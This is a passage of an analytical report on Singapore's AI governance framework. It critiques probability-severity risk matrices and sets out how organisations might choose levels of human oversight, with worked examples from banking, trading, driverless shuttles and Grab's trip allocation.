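In an extreme case, the probability and severity scores of every decision add up to 0.75. A decision with probability 0.40 and severity 0.35 is then rated low-low, with an expected harm of 0.14. One with probability 0.10 and severity 0.65 falls in a mixed cell, although its expected harm is only 0.065. All the low-low decisions have an expected harm above 0.125, and all the mixed ones are below it. An organisation that ranked mixed decisions above low-low ones would therefore be wrong every time, while one that tossed a coin would be right half the time. Cox called matrices "worse than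 useless" in such conditions.

The bank's wrongly blocked card payments are a milder version of this problem. The frequent inconvenience and the rare missed rent payment fall in the two mixed cells, and the grid doesn't show which matters more. The rare harm costs customers S$20,000 a day, while the frequent one costs them S$990.

### Finer scales and scores

A five-by-five grid with equal steps separates many risks that a two-by-two grid would combine, and its reversals tend to be smaller, but it can still give a higher score to the decision with the lower expected harm. A decision with probability 0.39 and severity 0.99 is in the second column and the fifth row, while one with 0.61 on both axes is in the fourth column and the fourth row. If the organisation multiplies the column and row numbers, as many do, the first decision scores 10 and the second scores 16, although the first has a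 slightly higher expected harm (0.39 against 0.37).

Multiplying the categories also creates a problem, because their numbers only show rank. A severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, collected 24 problems with matrices built on ordinal scales, including reversed rankings and neglect of uncertainty. He argued for replacing them with fully quantitative assessments that use ranges of values and probability distributions.

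For the master's thesis *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), Philip Thomas reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk management standards to find out whether matrices lead to better decisions. In a later paper, summarised in the society's magazine JPT, Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reported that they found no published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve risk management decisions, and several that found the method fundamentally flawed.

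One objection is that the scales are arbitrary, even in which end gets the highest number. Suppose one risk scores 5 for probability and 1 for severity, and another scores 2 and 3. If 5 is the worst score, the products are 5 and 6, so the second risk is worse. If the company reverses the scales so that 1 is the worst score, the first risk scores 1 and 5, and the second scores 4 and 3. The products are now 5 and 12, and because a lower product is worse, the first risk is now rated worse, even though neither risk has changed.

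PDPC's grid avoids this fault because it has no numbers, and with only two values on each axis, reversing the scale could not change the order anyway. A company that extends the grid to five levels and multiplies the scores gains some detail but introduces the fault. If it has good enough information to choose among five levels, it can usually estimate a rough probability and loss instead.

### How people read a risk matrix

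The arithmetic assumes that readers take from a matrix exactly the information it contains. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption in two randomised online experiments, which gave a total of 2,699 participants information about risks in text or in matrices of different designs. The matrices were not always better than text.

Labels made the clearest difference to how well participants understood the matrix. On many matrices, each step up the scale multiplies the probability or the impact, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the labels run 1, 2, 3, as if the steps were equal. Participants understood the matrix better when the labels also grew by multiplication. Making the cells grow seemed to help too, but less. Neither change affected people's preference for reducing a risk's impact rather than its likelihood.

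These findings apply only partly to PDPC's matrix, because Sutherland and colleagues tested how people read a finished matrix, whereas PDPC's users have to fill one in. But somebody usually presents the result to a manager or a board, and the labels "high" and "low" tell them very little. Two directors can look at the same cell and imagine probabilities of 5% and 60%. It would be easy to print the estimates next to the cell.

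Studies of coloured risk matrices found that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, according to a leaflet by Cambridge University's Winton Centre. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use risk matrices, were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

Cases A and B show how this bias could misdirect spending. Suppose an organisation colours the high-high cell red and the others amber. It can cut the probability of Case B from 0.55 to 0.49, which turns the case amber and removes 0.03 of expected harm. For the same money, it can instead cut the probability of Case A from 0.45 to 0.30, which removes 0.14 of expected harm but leaves the case amber. A manager who has to report progress would be tempted by the first option, though the second prevents more than four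 times as much expected harm.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Using PDPC's matrix requires an estimate of the probability of harm. An organisation may not have one for a new system, and the matrix has no cell for "unknown".

Sometimes an organisation is uncertain about the probability of harm only because it has too little data, and it can then calculate how uncertain it is. Suppose a bank tests a new fraud system on 1,000 legitimate payments and the system wrongly blocks none of them. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 0.3%. At one million payments a day, the system could therefore still wrongly block almost 3,000 a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tests without an error.

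Additional testing is less useful when future conditions may differ from those tested. Fraudsters change their methods once they learn what a model detects. A chatbot receives requests that its designers never imagined, and the risk from a stock-picking algorithm depends on how many competitors adopt the same one. Researchers call it *deep uncertainty* when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system will interact with its surroundings or which probabilities to use. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risk, where the odds can be worked out, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

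Deep uncertainty is a problem for the critics as well. Krisper's probability distributions are a clear improvement where there is data to base them on, but without data somebody has to invent the distribution, and a precise-looking curve could mislead a board more than the word "high" would. A quantitative assessment can still include a range. An organisation that believes a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.7 has to choose one column of PDPC's matrix, and that choice doesn't record how uncertain it was.

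An organisation doesn't need to estimate the probability of harm if it would oversee the decision the same way whether that probability was high or low. This will often be the case for shirt recommendations, where even frequent errors do little damage. It is less likely when the harm is severe, and the organisation should then also give more weight to whether it could reverse the harm.

An organisation can also work out how likely harm would have to be to justify a human check. If a check costs S$2 and a harmful error costs the customer S$2,000, checking is worthwhile when more than one decision in 1,000 would be harmful, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the threshold is one in 500. People who can't estimate the probability may still be able to agree on whether it is above or below that threshold. If they can't, the cautious course is to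 treat it as high, start with a small number of users and keep records until there is evidence for a lower rating.

The British government's Central Digital and Data Office has guidance for teams that build or buy AI that is more open about uncertainty than Singapore's matrix. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* uses probing questions to identify risks, records each one, and then gives an overall profile with the probabilities of different degrees of success and failure. These probabilities are only as reliable as the team's answers, but they show the reader that several outcomes are possible.

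### The defence of a simple grid

People who use risk matrices at work tend to defend them on different grounds from the ones critics attack. The risk practitioner Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can produce misleading ratings when users are inexperienced or biased. But he finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, where they keep participants on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. If a bank's engineer rates the harm from a blocked payment as low and its complaints manager rates it as high, they will have to explain why, and the engineer may learn that blocked payments have caused customers to miss their rent.

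Talbot also objects to how critics test matrices. He argues that their findings are mainly valid within their own studies, because they examine a poorly defined matrix separately from the information that people put into it. The calculation with random pairs is open to this objection, since no organisation's decisions are spread evenly over the grid. However, negative correlation also occurs in real risks, and a good discussion does not change the shape of the cells.

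*The Matrix Reloaded*, by the consultancy Risktec, says the method promotes discussion and a common understanding of risks, but warns that people can abuse it by not thinking very hard because it looks simple, or by using it to justify a decision they have already made. The second danger is serious under PDPC's Framework, because the organisation that rates the harm also saves money if the rating is low.

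Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that after Bratvold presented the criticisms at an oil industry conference, practitioners in the audience replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold answered that risk management is too important for simplicity to be the goal, and that using matrices means "we are having the wrong conversation". He added that over-sophisticated simulations weren't needed either.

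The expense of a full quantitative study is a better reason for small firms to use PDPC's matrix than for banks to use it. A shop with ten employees and no statistician can fill in the matrix in an afternoon, and would probably do nothing if the only alternative were a full study. But the shop could also multiply rough estimates of how often a harm happens and how much it costs. It already needs both estimates to rate the harm honestly, and multiplying them takes a few seconds, so the matrix saves it very little work.

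The grid can also be used to pick out cases for closer study. The cut-offs then matter a great deal, because the expected harm of a decision in the low-low cell can be as high as the product of the two cut-offs. With both at 0.5, a decision with an expected harm of almost 0.25 could escape further study. With both at 0.2, the limit is 0.04, though far fewer decisions would avoid further study. A bank could set its cut-offs at a 1% chance of harm per customer per year and a loss of S$100. It would then know that no harm in the low-low cell costs the average customer more than S$1 a year, or a million customers more than S$1 million a year in total, and could decide whether that was acceptable.

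A two-by-two grid is a sensible first step when used as a filter for choosing which decisions to study more closely, with low cut-offs and the estimates kept on file. PDPC did not present it as a filter. Under the Framework, an organisation goes directly from the matrix to a level of human involvement, so it has to add the closer study itself.

Critics have shown that matrices can mislead, and defenders report that they are useful in meetings, but neither side has compared organisations that use a matrix with similar ones that don't. Until somebody does, the mathematical objections deserve more weight than the testimonials, because anyone can check the mathematics.

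### The Monetary Authority's richer scheme

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, chose a more detailed method in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the guidelines set out MAS's supervisory expectations and apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms may tailor their approach to their own risk profiles, according to *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026).

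The guidelines are not yet in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capabilities take effect a year later.

In its November 2025 draft, MAS asked institutions to assess the *risk materiality* of each AI use, system or model, meaning roughly how much the risk matters. According to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, the assessment had to cover at least impact, complexity and reliance.

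| | PDPC's matrix | MAS's draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Probability and severity of harm | At least impact, complexity and reliance |
| Safeguards | Not specified whether to rate before or after them | Rate both before and after them |
| What the rating determines | The level of human involvement | The strength of many controls, including testing and explainability |
| Risks across systems | Each decision separately | Periodic review of the total across all AI in the institution |

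Impact corresponds roughly to severity, but probability is not on the list. This may be an advantage for new systems, since a bank that cannot say how often a model will fail can usually tell how complex it is and how much the business relies on its output. Both help indicate the danger, because staff are less likely to foresee how a complex model will fail, and a bank that relies heavily on a model is less likely to notice its failures. But complexity and reliance are poor substitutes for a measured error rate once the bank has one, since a simple, rule-like model can be wrong constantly and a complex one can be very accurate.

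Rating the risk both before and after safeguards also keeps a bank from treating its reviewers' success as a reason to dismiss them. This works only if the bank leaves the reviewers out when it first judges how much it relies on the AI. Otherwise the first rating already includes their effect, and the two ratings don't differ as they should.

The scheme is too demanding for a small business, but financial institutions have had help with it. In March 2026 MAS published a handbook developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Institutions could use it before the final guidelines appeared. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, it covers how to identify where an institution uses AI, assess materiality and build an inventory of systems.

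Cox's criticism also applies to MAS's scheme, even though it has more dimensions. If a bank scores impact, complexity and reliance as low, medium or high, each score combines very different risks, and the bank needs a rule for merging the three scores into one. A simple, lightly used model that could ruin a few customers might score high on impact and low on the other two. A bank that uses the highest score would rate the model high, while a bank that uses the median would rate it low.

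## Choosing a level of human involvement from the rating

After rating a decision, an organisation has to turn the rating into a level of human involvement, but neither edition of the Framework contains a rule for doing so.

*Singapore's AI Governance Framework*, a commentary on the 2019 edition, reports no explicit mapping between the matrix and the three levels of human involvement, only an implication that human control should increase with the severity and probability of harm. Some readers assume that a mapping exists. For example, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure, describes the levels as "calibrated to a probability-severity matrix", but the commentary is closer to the framework's text.

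### The levels that PDPC assigned

In both editions, PDPC marks a level of human involvement on only one grid, for its example of a shop that recommends food. It chooses "human-out-of-the-loop" based on low severity alone, noting that the probability of a poor recommendation may be high or low. The example therefore covers both cells in the bottom row, but only for a harm that customers can avoid by not buying. Customers can't decline a wrongly blocked payment, even though the harm may be just as minor.

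Neither edition has an example for the top row, since PDPC dropped its 2018 pairing of high probability and high severity with human-in-the-loop. Suppose an organisation restores that pairing and leaves humans out of the loop when both ratings are low. Each of the two mixed cells could still have any of the three levels, which makes nine possible tables. Four of them follow from simple rules:

| Rule | Unlikely but severe harm | Likely but minor harm |
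|---|---|---|
| Severity alone decides | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| One high rating puts a decision at the middle level | Over the loop | Over the loop |
| The higher of the two ratings decides | In the loop | In the loop |
| The lower of the two ratings decides | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

All of these rules are consistent with the general grid, and none assigns less oversight to a greater risk. So two companies could both follow the Framework and still treat the same rare, severe harm in opposite ways.

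PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, an infographic for the 2020 edition, replaces the grid with a single line running from low to high severity and probability of harm. Human-out-of-the-loop is at the low end, for uses such as recommendation engines. Human-over-the-loop is in the middle, for uses such as GPS navigation, and human-in-the-loop is at the high end, for uses such as medical diagnosis.

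The line is clearer than either edition about the two extremes. But an organisation can place a mixed case on it only after deciding how much weight to give each rating, which PDPC does not specify. Equal weights would put both mixed cells in the middle, at human-over-the-loop. That would conflict with the food example in the same infographic, which considers the nature and seriousness of the harm but not its likelihood. There, PDPC again suggests leaving humans out of the loop because severity is low, though more tentatively, as an approach that "could be considered for adoption".

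*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme with a similar gap. Its three-by-three matrix rates risk by how much the AI influences the decision and by the consequence of an error, and each level of risk is assigned a form of oversight. The highest risks require "human-in-command", where the AI only supports a human who holds primary authority. Medium and medium-high risks call for human-in-the-loop, and low to medium risks for human-on-the-loop. "Medium" therefore falls under two forms of oversight, and it is also the rating when one axis is high and the other low. The paper also assigns bank loans to human-in-the-loop in one passage and human-in-command in another.

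### Different answers for the two mixed cells

Of the bank's 1,000 wrongful payment blocks a day, 990 cost customers about S$1 each and ten cost S$2,000 each, so the two mixed cells may need different treatment. Suppose the fraud system also blocks 500 fraudulent payments, and staff can check a block for S$2 and catch half of the wrongful ones.

Checking all 1,500 blocks costs S$3,000 a day. It prevents about S$495 of the frequent, minor harm and S$10,000 of the rare, severe harm, so the checks are worth their cost only because they prevent the severe harm. If only one customer a day suffered the severe harm, the checks would cost about twice as much as they saved.

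The bank can do better by giving different blocks different levels of involvement. If 100 of the 1,500 blocks involve rent or travel, and these include all ten severe cases, checking only those 100 costs S$200 a day and still prevents S$10,000 of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes effective designs in this way, with human approval above a certain value or for vulnerable people and lighter oversight elsewhere. (It uses "over the loop" for humans who set objectives and review overall results, whereas PDPC treats "over" and "on" as the same level.)

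A lender could let its system approve loans but send every proposed refusal to staff. Staff review would protect applicants from wrongful refusals but not from loans they cannot afford to repay, so the lender would need to check for that harm separately.

### Reversibility and recourse

A footnote in the 2020 edition lists three factors besides probability and severity that may be relevant: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it can be reversed and the person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. PDPC does not rank these factors or explain how each should change the level of human involvement.

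Reversibility is probably the most useful factor for the mixed cells, because the level of involvement determines whether a human can act before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, or only afterwards, if the organisation accepts complaints. If a hospital's mistake could kill a patient, correcting it later is useless, so there is a strong case for human approval in advance even if the mistake is rare. Supervision and a fast appeal may be enough for a bank that could restore a wrongly frozen account within minutes.

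A decision can cause lasting harm even if the organisation later reverses it. In the 2019 edition, PDPC described a loan refusal as reversible if the applicant can provide more evidence of creditworthiness. But another buyer may have bought the flat the applicant wanted by the time the lender approves the loan. The organisation should therefore ask how quickly it could correct the decision and what the person would have lost by then.

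Recourse can exist without reversibility, and reversibility without recourse, although PDPC treats recourse as a corollary of reversibility. A patient may receive compensation for an irreversible injury. An employer could easily reconsider a rejected job applicant, but the applicant may never learn that a model made a mistake. An organisation should treat recourse as a reason for less human involvement only if the people affected would know about the decision, know how to object, and get an answer in time for it to help.

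Whether the harm is physical or intangible is less useful for choosing a level. A false report of fraud to the police does intangible harm but could lead to someone losing their job, though PDPC presumably thought that physical harm calls for more human involvement. Both this factor and reversibility overlap with severity. If an organisation has already rated a harm as severe because it is permanent, raising the level again for irreversibility would count the same fact twice. It should decide beforehand whether to consider permanence when rating severity or when choosing the level.

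Singapore's newer framework for AI agents gives reversibility more prominence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the framework's four triggers for human approval as irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries.

Kandikatla and Radeljić add a useful factor that PDPC's footnote leaves out, *detectability*, which is whether anyone could notice an error before it causes harm. Human-over-the-loop oversight depends on this. A supervisor can see a warehouse robot heading towards a colleague, but can't tell from a stream of loan refusals which applicants would have repaid. Watching the system would therefore do little to help those applicants.

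### Whether a human would improve the decision

The World Economic Forum's self-assessment guide gives other criteria for this choice under question 3.2. The Forum suggests human-in-the-loop where human judgement can significantly improve a decision, as in pricing million-dollar commodity bids, or where the decision needs subjective judgement, as in forecasting market share for long-term plans. It suggests human-out-of-the-loop where a model makes thousands or millions of small decisions and reviewing every recommendation is impractical, as with an airline's forecasts of spare parts or a shop's daily restocking. At this level, the Forum considers it important that the organisation can explain the decisions to individuals in simple terms.

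None of these examples is mainly about harm to a person. A bad commodity bid mainly costs the company that makes it. The guide's criteria help a business decide where staff time is most valuable, which may not be where mistakes do the most harm. If a government agency used AI to make a million small decisions a month about payments to poor families, the volume would favor human-out-of-the-loop, but a missed payment could leave a family without food. The guide does not explain which consideration should take priority.

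In its response to the 2019 edition, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI suggested a better test. A company would compare the likelihood and severity of the AI's false positives and false negatives with those of human decision-makers, decide how much of this risk it was willing to accept, and set the amount of human oversight accordingly.

Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants, while its staff, working alone, wrongly reject 5%. Staff who overrule the model whenever they disagree may make the results worse. They are more likely to help if they have information the model lacks. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of an applicant with a recent job change or temporary financial hardship. The lender could ask staff to look for such circumstances instead of repeating the whole assessment.

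The World Economic Forum also lists risk appetite, user experience and operating cost as factors. Risk appetite can justify more or less human involvement. User experience and operating cost are usually reasons for less, since human review slows customers down and is expensive at high volume. All three reflect the organisation's own preferences, and the guide sets no limit on how far they can outweigh harm to other people.

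A safer approach is to set a minimum level of involvement based on the harm, then use cost and convenience to choose between arrangements that meet it. Cost still matters, because a hospital that spends money on pointless checks has less to spend on treating patients. But the expense of review is a weak reason to lower the minimum when the organisation keeps the savings and somebody else bears the harm.

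### Sending uncertain cases to staff

An organisation that can't review every AI decision can review those in which the model's confidence is lowest. The World Economic Forum suggests using statistical confidence levels to identify them. Staff review a result if the model's confidence in it falls below a set threshold.

The guide does not say how to set the threshold, but the organisation can adapt the earlier break-even calculation for human checks. If the confidence figure is the true chance that the model is right, a review is worthwhile when confidence is below

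1 − *c* / (*r* × *L*)

where *c* is the cost of the review, *r* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *L* is the loss from an error. If a review costs S$2, the thresholds are:

| Loss from an error | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| S$20 | Review below 90% confidence | Review below 80% |
| S$200 | Review below 99% | Review below 98% |
| S$2,000 | Review below 99.9% | Review below 99.8% |

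Severity determines the threshold, and the model's confidence in each case replaces the single probability rating. The organisation can therefore treat doubtful and clear cases differently, even though they come from the same system and would share a cell on the matrix. The formula uses expected loss, so an organisation that gives extra weight to catastrophic harm should set a higher threshold.

Suppose a lender's model decides 10,000 applications. It is 99% confident about 7,000 of them, 90% confident about 2,000, and 70% confident about 1,000. If these figures are accurate, it makes 70, 200 and 300 errors in the three groups. Staff who review only the least certain group examine a tenth of the applications and see more than half of the 570 errors. If they also review the middle group, they see 500 errors, and the other 70 are in applications that nobody checks.

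These results depend on the model's confidence figures being accurate. If the model is right only 95% of the time when it is 99% confident, the unchecked group contains 350 errors instead of 70. The lender should compare the model's confidence with actual outcomes and keep reviewing a random sample of the confident cases. Otherwise, it may never discover that the threshold is wrong.

A model can also report high confidence on inputs unlike any in its training data. For safety-critical systems, the World Economic Forum suggests referring cases to a human when the model's uncertainty is very high, which may happen when the data fall outside the training range or there were too few training examples. PDPC similarly suggests using models that can recognise new variables and flag them to a human. It also suggests that explanations could focus on why a model had a certain level of confidence, which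 would help a reviewer see what to check.

In practice, confidence thresholds can combine all three levels of involvement, although the guide presents them as a form of human-over-the-loop. A low-confidence case is human-in-the-loop if it waits for a staff member's decision. The other cases are human-over-the-loop only if somebody monitors them and can intervene. Otherwise they are human-out-of-the-loop, and the organisation should describe them that way.

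### Taking control or shutting down safely

PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or shut it down safely where control is not possible. This advice applies whatever the probability of harm, so it sets a minimum level of human involvement for part of the top left cell. If an accident could kill someone, however unlikely it is, the organisation should not use human-out-of-the-loop in PDPC's strict sense, with no option of override. But the advice doesn't require human-in-the-loop. A supervisor with working controls would satisfy it, and apparently so would someone who can only stop the system.

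A stop button is not always enough for a safe shutdown. The World Economic Forum refers to a "graceful shutdown" or a return to a safe state. Passengers in a car that loses power in the fast lane are still in danger, and a ventilator cannot stop safely unless a replacement is ready. The organisation has to work out what a safe state would be in each situation, then test whether the system can reach it after a failure.

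PDPC doesn't define "safety-critical", and the World Economic Forum marks its question on the subject as relevant only in limited scenarios. The term usually refers to systems whose failure could injure or kill people, so a trading algorithm that could quickly wipe out people's savings would probably not count. It would be sensible to require a safe way to stop any system whose errors can rapidly cause severe physical or financial harm.

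### High-speed trading

PDPC's footnote gives high-speed trading as a case where human-in-the-loop oversight would not be feasible. A person cannot approve orders that a system sends many times a second. Severity alone would still point towards the highest level of involvement, because a faulty algorithm can lose enormous sums or disrupt a market.

The potential losses are just as large when human approval is unfeasible, so the firm has to control them in another way. People can approve the trading strategy, the amount of money at risk and the conditions under which the system must stop, even if they never see an individual order before it goes out. For large real-time systems such as trading platforms, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI recommended continual oversight, planning for systemic risks, and the capacity to respond quickly and effectively to failures.

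Human-over-the-loop may also be too slow. If an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the algorithm will have sent 10,000 orders. At an average loss of S$10 an order, the firm loses S$100,000. An automatic limit that halts trading after losses of S$20,000 would act after two seconds. The firm also needs a plan for the investments it still holds when trading stops, because their value may keep falling.

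Whether human review is feasible depends partly on the organisation's own choices. If a trading firm chooses to compete on speed, or a lender chooses to promise an answer in ten seconds, and then reports that human review is unfeasible, the reason is its business model. Either could slow down, at least for the largest trades or the most doubtful loans. Before accepting that human approval is unfeasible, an organisation should ask whether the task requires that speed or is only more profitable with it.

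### Driverless vehicles

Speed matters much more when a car has to brake for a pedestrian. PDPC calls human-in-the-loop oversight impractical for driverless vehicles. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second, so if a passenger took two seconds to approve emergency braking, the car would travel about 28 metres before braking.

Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance require human confirmation or strict human authority. But waiting for confirmation would make a self-driving car more dangerous. Their recommendation sets the level of human involvement by severity without considering whether that involvement is feasible.

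Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) has used something close to human-over-the-loop for driverless shuttles in Punggol, a residential district. LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* sets out a phased approach with real-time monitoring of every shuttle. The vehicles must pass a test on a closed circuit before they run on public roads without passengers. LTA also promises a safety operator will always be on board to take control if necessary.

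Having a safety officer on board does not guarantee that they can act in time. LTA (2026) reported that on 17 January a safety officer could not complete a manoeuvre in time and the vehicle hit a road divider. LTA and the operator, ComfortDelGro, then reviewed their procedures for switching between autonomous and manual driving and for when the officer should intervene. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way to woman* (2026) reported that on 5 November a shuttle failed to give way to a woman and child at a crossing. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported that parents of young children were particularly worried but that residents were open to the trials continuing.

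The Framework's advice on taking control therefore needs a time limit. An organisation should estimate how long a human would need to notice a problem, understand it and act, and compare that with how quickly harm could occur. If the human needs three seconds and the danger develops in one, the vehicle must handle it alone. Testing must then provide the evidence that the vehicle is safe, and the operator is useful mainly for slower problems, such as a blocked road or a failing sensor.

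So an organisation can rule out a level of human involvement as infeasible, but it should still deal with a severe harm. PDPC doesn't make this explicit, and a company could read the footnote as permission to reduce oversight without replacing it. That would be the wrong conclusion to draw from trading or driverless vehicles. Organisations need stronger testing, automatic limits and safe shutdown the less a human can do at the time.

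### Deciding not to automate

The matrix has no cell for "do not use AI". PDPC's advice to consider a solution without AI comes earlier in the Framework, so an organisation that goes straight to the matrix may overlook that option. The self-assessment guide also includes questions about whether AI can address the problem and whether using it would be consistent with the organisation's values and society's expectations.

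The guide's section on internal governance suggests that organisations whose departments make their own decisions about AI could use a predetermined whitelist or blacklist. The blacklist could include applications that would probably cause overall harm and direct injury. The World Economic Forum considers clear rules about what is off limits useful where AI is hard to track, since a central team may not hear about a project until it is already running.

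There is a good case for not automating a decision when the harm would be severe and irreversible, no human could intervene in time, and the system has no safe state. There is also a case for not automating when an organisation lacks the evidence to rule out such a harm, or the staff to make a required human check meaningful. For example, one reviewer handling a thousand decisions an hour would have less than four seconds for each. The organisation would nominally have a human in the loop, but it would be more honest to narrow the system's use or abandon it.

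Not automating also has risks. If a driverless shuttle would have fewer accidents than a human driver, keeping the human driver would cause avoidable injuries. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI proposed a comparison with human error rates, which applies here too. But an organisation can often delay automation without rejecting it permanently, for example by running the model alongside its staff and comparing their decisions before the model affects anybody.

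### A procedure for choosing a level

The procedure below is a reconstruction. PDPC and the World Economic Forum supply most of the factors, but neither puts them in this order, and the rules for the mixed cells are an interpretation.

1. Rule out uses that the organisation has blacklisted, and ask whether a process without AI would work as well.
2. Place each harm in its own cell, and separate the cases that can cause severe harm from the rest where possible.
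3. Start with human-in-the-loop if both ratings are high and human-out-of-the-loop if both are low.
4. If the harm is unlikely but severe, start with human-in-the-loop. Use human-over-the-loop if a supervisor could notice and stop an error in time, or if the organisation could fully undo the harm.
5. If the harm is likely but minor, try to reduce the error rate first. Use human-out-of-the-loop if people can ignore the result or correct it easily, and human-over-the-loop if they can't.
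6. Check that a human could do the job properly in the time available. If not, slow the system down, limit what it can do, or add automatic limits and a safe shutdown. If severe harm would still be uncontrolled, do not automate the decision.
7. Choose the cheapest and most convenient arrangement that passes these checks, including any confidence threshold for referring cases to staff, and record the reasons.

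## How companies applied the matrix in published cases

PDPC has published one invented example of the matrix in use, two short accounts of companies choosing a level of human involvement, and 16 longer company cases. Only Grab and DBS Bank report weighing both the probability and the severity of harm when they chose a level, and neither says which cell of the matrix its decision fell in. The other companies mostly gave other reasons for their choices.

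### The online food shop

PDPC invented the example of an online shop that recommends food based on customers' browsing and past purchases. PDPC defines the harm as a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's perceived needs. It rates that harm as low in severity and leaves humans out of the loop whatever the probability.

Probability makes no difference here because a bad recommendation does little harm. If nine out of ten suggestions are useless, the customer only has to scroll past nine products. The shop has a commercial reason to improve the system, but paying staff to approve each suggestion would cost far more than the customer's wasted attention is worth.

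In the 2019 version of the example, PDPC noted that the system might consistently promote sugary drinks to certain people and that, given heightened concerns about diabetes, the shop should consider adjusting the model to promote such drinks less. In 2020 PDPC kept the advice to review the rating regularly but removed the passage about sugary drinks, and did not mention the removal in its summary of updates.

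The sugary drinks undermine the definition of harm as well as the low rating. Recommending cola to a customer who loves it meets a perceived need, so it is a success by the shop's definition, and a more accurate system will make more such recommendations. The customer's freedom to refuse is also less reassuring when the shop picks products because its data show that this customer rarely refuses them.

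The low rating also depends on judging each recommendation separately. If the shop suggests three sugary drinks a week and the customer buys one in five, that makes 156 suggestions and about 31 drinks a year. No single drink looks harmful, but the total may matter a good deal for a customer with diabetes. The shop could have considered this from the start, because sugar's effect on that customer doesn't depend on how worried the public is, though PDPC presented this as a case of changing social norms.

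The level of human involvement may still be right. PDPC's remedy was to adjust the model, and a reviewer who saw a single cola recommendation would have no reason to stop it. The pattern appears only across several months of recommendations to the same customer, so the shop can leave humans out of individual recommendations if someone checks the totals.

### Suade Labs and regulatory advice

Suade Labs keeps a human in the loop for its regulatory software's recommendations. According to PDPC, it does so because interpreting the results takes legal or policy knowledge, and because a client that followed wrong advice could face significant costs for breaking the rules. The second reason concerns severity. PDPC gives no estimate of how often the advice is wrong, so Suade seems to have based its decision on severity without considering probability.

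Suade's software normally favours false alarms over missed cases, but its human-over-the-loop tuning can reverse this for clients who prefer it. A client that asks for fewer false alarms will probably get more missed cases, which are the more serious error. The human check also becomes less useful, because experts may have nothing on the screen to correct when the software fails to flag a relevant rule. Tuning should therefore get its own rating instead of being treated as a matter of taste.

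### Grab's trip allocation

Grab, the ride-hailing company, leaves humans out of the loop when its AI matches passengers with drivers. According to PDPC, Grab considered the volume of decisions, more than 5,000 a minute, and the severity and probability of harm to users if the model worked badly. It concluded that a human could not feasibly make allocations that quickly, and that a poor allocation often causes "little or no harm to life". Grab continuously reviews the model's performance.

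If a person took ten seconds to check each allocation, checking 5,000 allocations a minute would require about 833 people working at once. If that rate held all day, three shifts would require roughly 2,500 people, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

The figure is less decisive than it sounds because every trip also brings in revenue. At an assumed wage of S$15 an hour, ten seconds of work costs about four cents. A better argument for Grab is that the checker could contribute little. Ten seconds is not enough to compare all the nearby drivers, and changing one allocation affects who is free for the next passenger. The first passenger also has to wait during the check.

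Grab's reasoning about harm is weaker. Wrongful loan refusals and job rejections rarely threaten anyone's life either, so a company that used this test could rate almost any office decision as low in severity. Grab also seems to have had passengers in mind, although each allocation also affects a driver's pay.

Grab acknowledges much of this in its public explanation of how matching works. It gives priority to drivers who accept trips automatically and rewards those with high passenger ratings. Some drivers in Singapore also get priority under a scheme called Emerald Circle. Grab says that it wants all drivers to earn an adequate income and that it does not penalise them for taking breaks.

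A lost trip may cost a driver only a few dollars, but the loss can recur. Stomp's *Platform operators must report suspected illegal work* cites a median income for platform workers of S$1,500 to S$2,500 a month, a figure given in Parliament in 2024. If the algorithm reduces a driver's monthly income of S$2,000 by 5%, the driver loses S$100 a month, or S$1,200 a year. As with the sugary drinks, an assessor who considers one decision at a time would miss the cumulative harm.

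Drivers may not be able to tell whether it is happening. Platform workers do not know how trips are assigned or earnings calculated, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Folk tradecrafts, black boxes and caches*. Malay Mail (2025) reported that NTUC, Singapore's trade union congress, linked unstable incomes to uncertainty over job allocation and to earnings determined by algorithms. In September 2025 a member of parliament asked the government to consider a committee on how platforms allocate work (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQ on Proposal for Formation of “Algorithm Committee”*, 2025).

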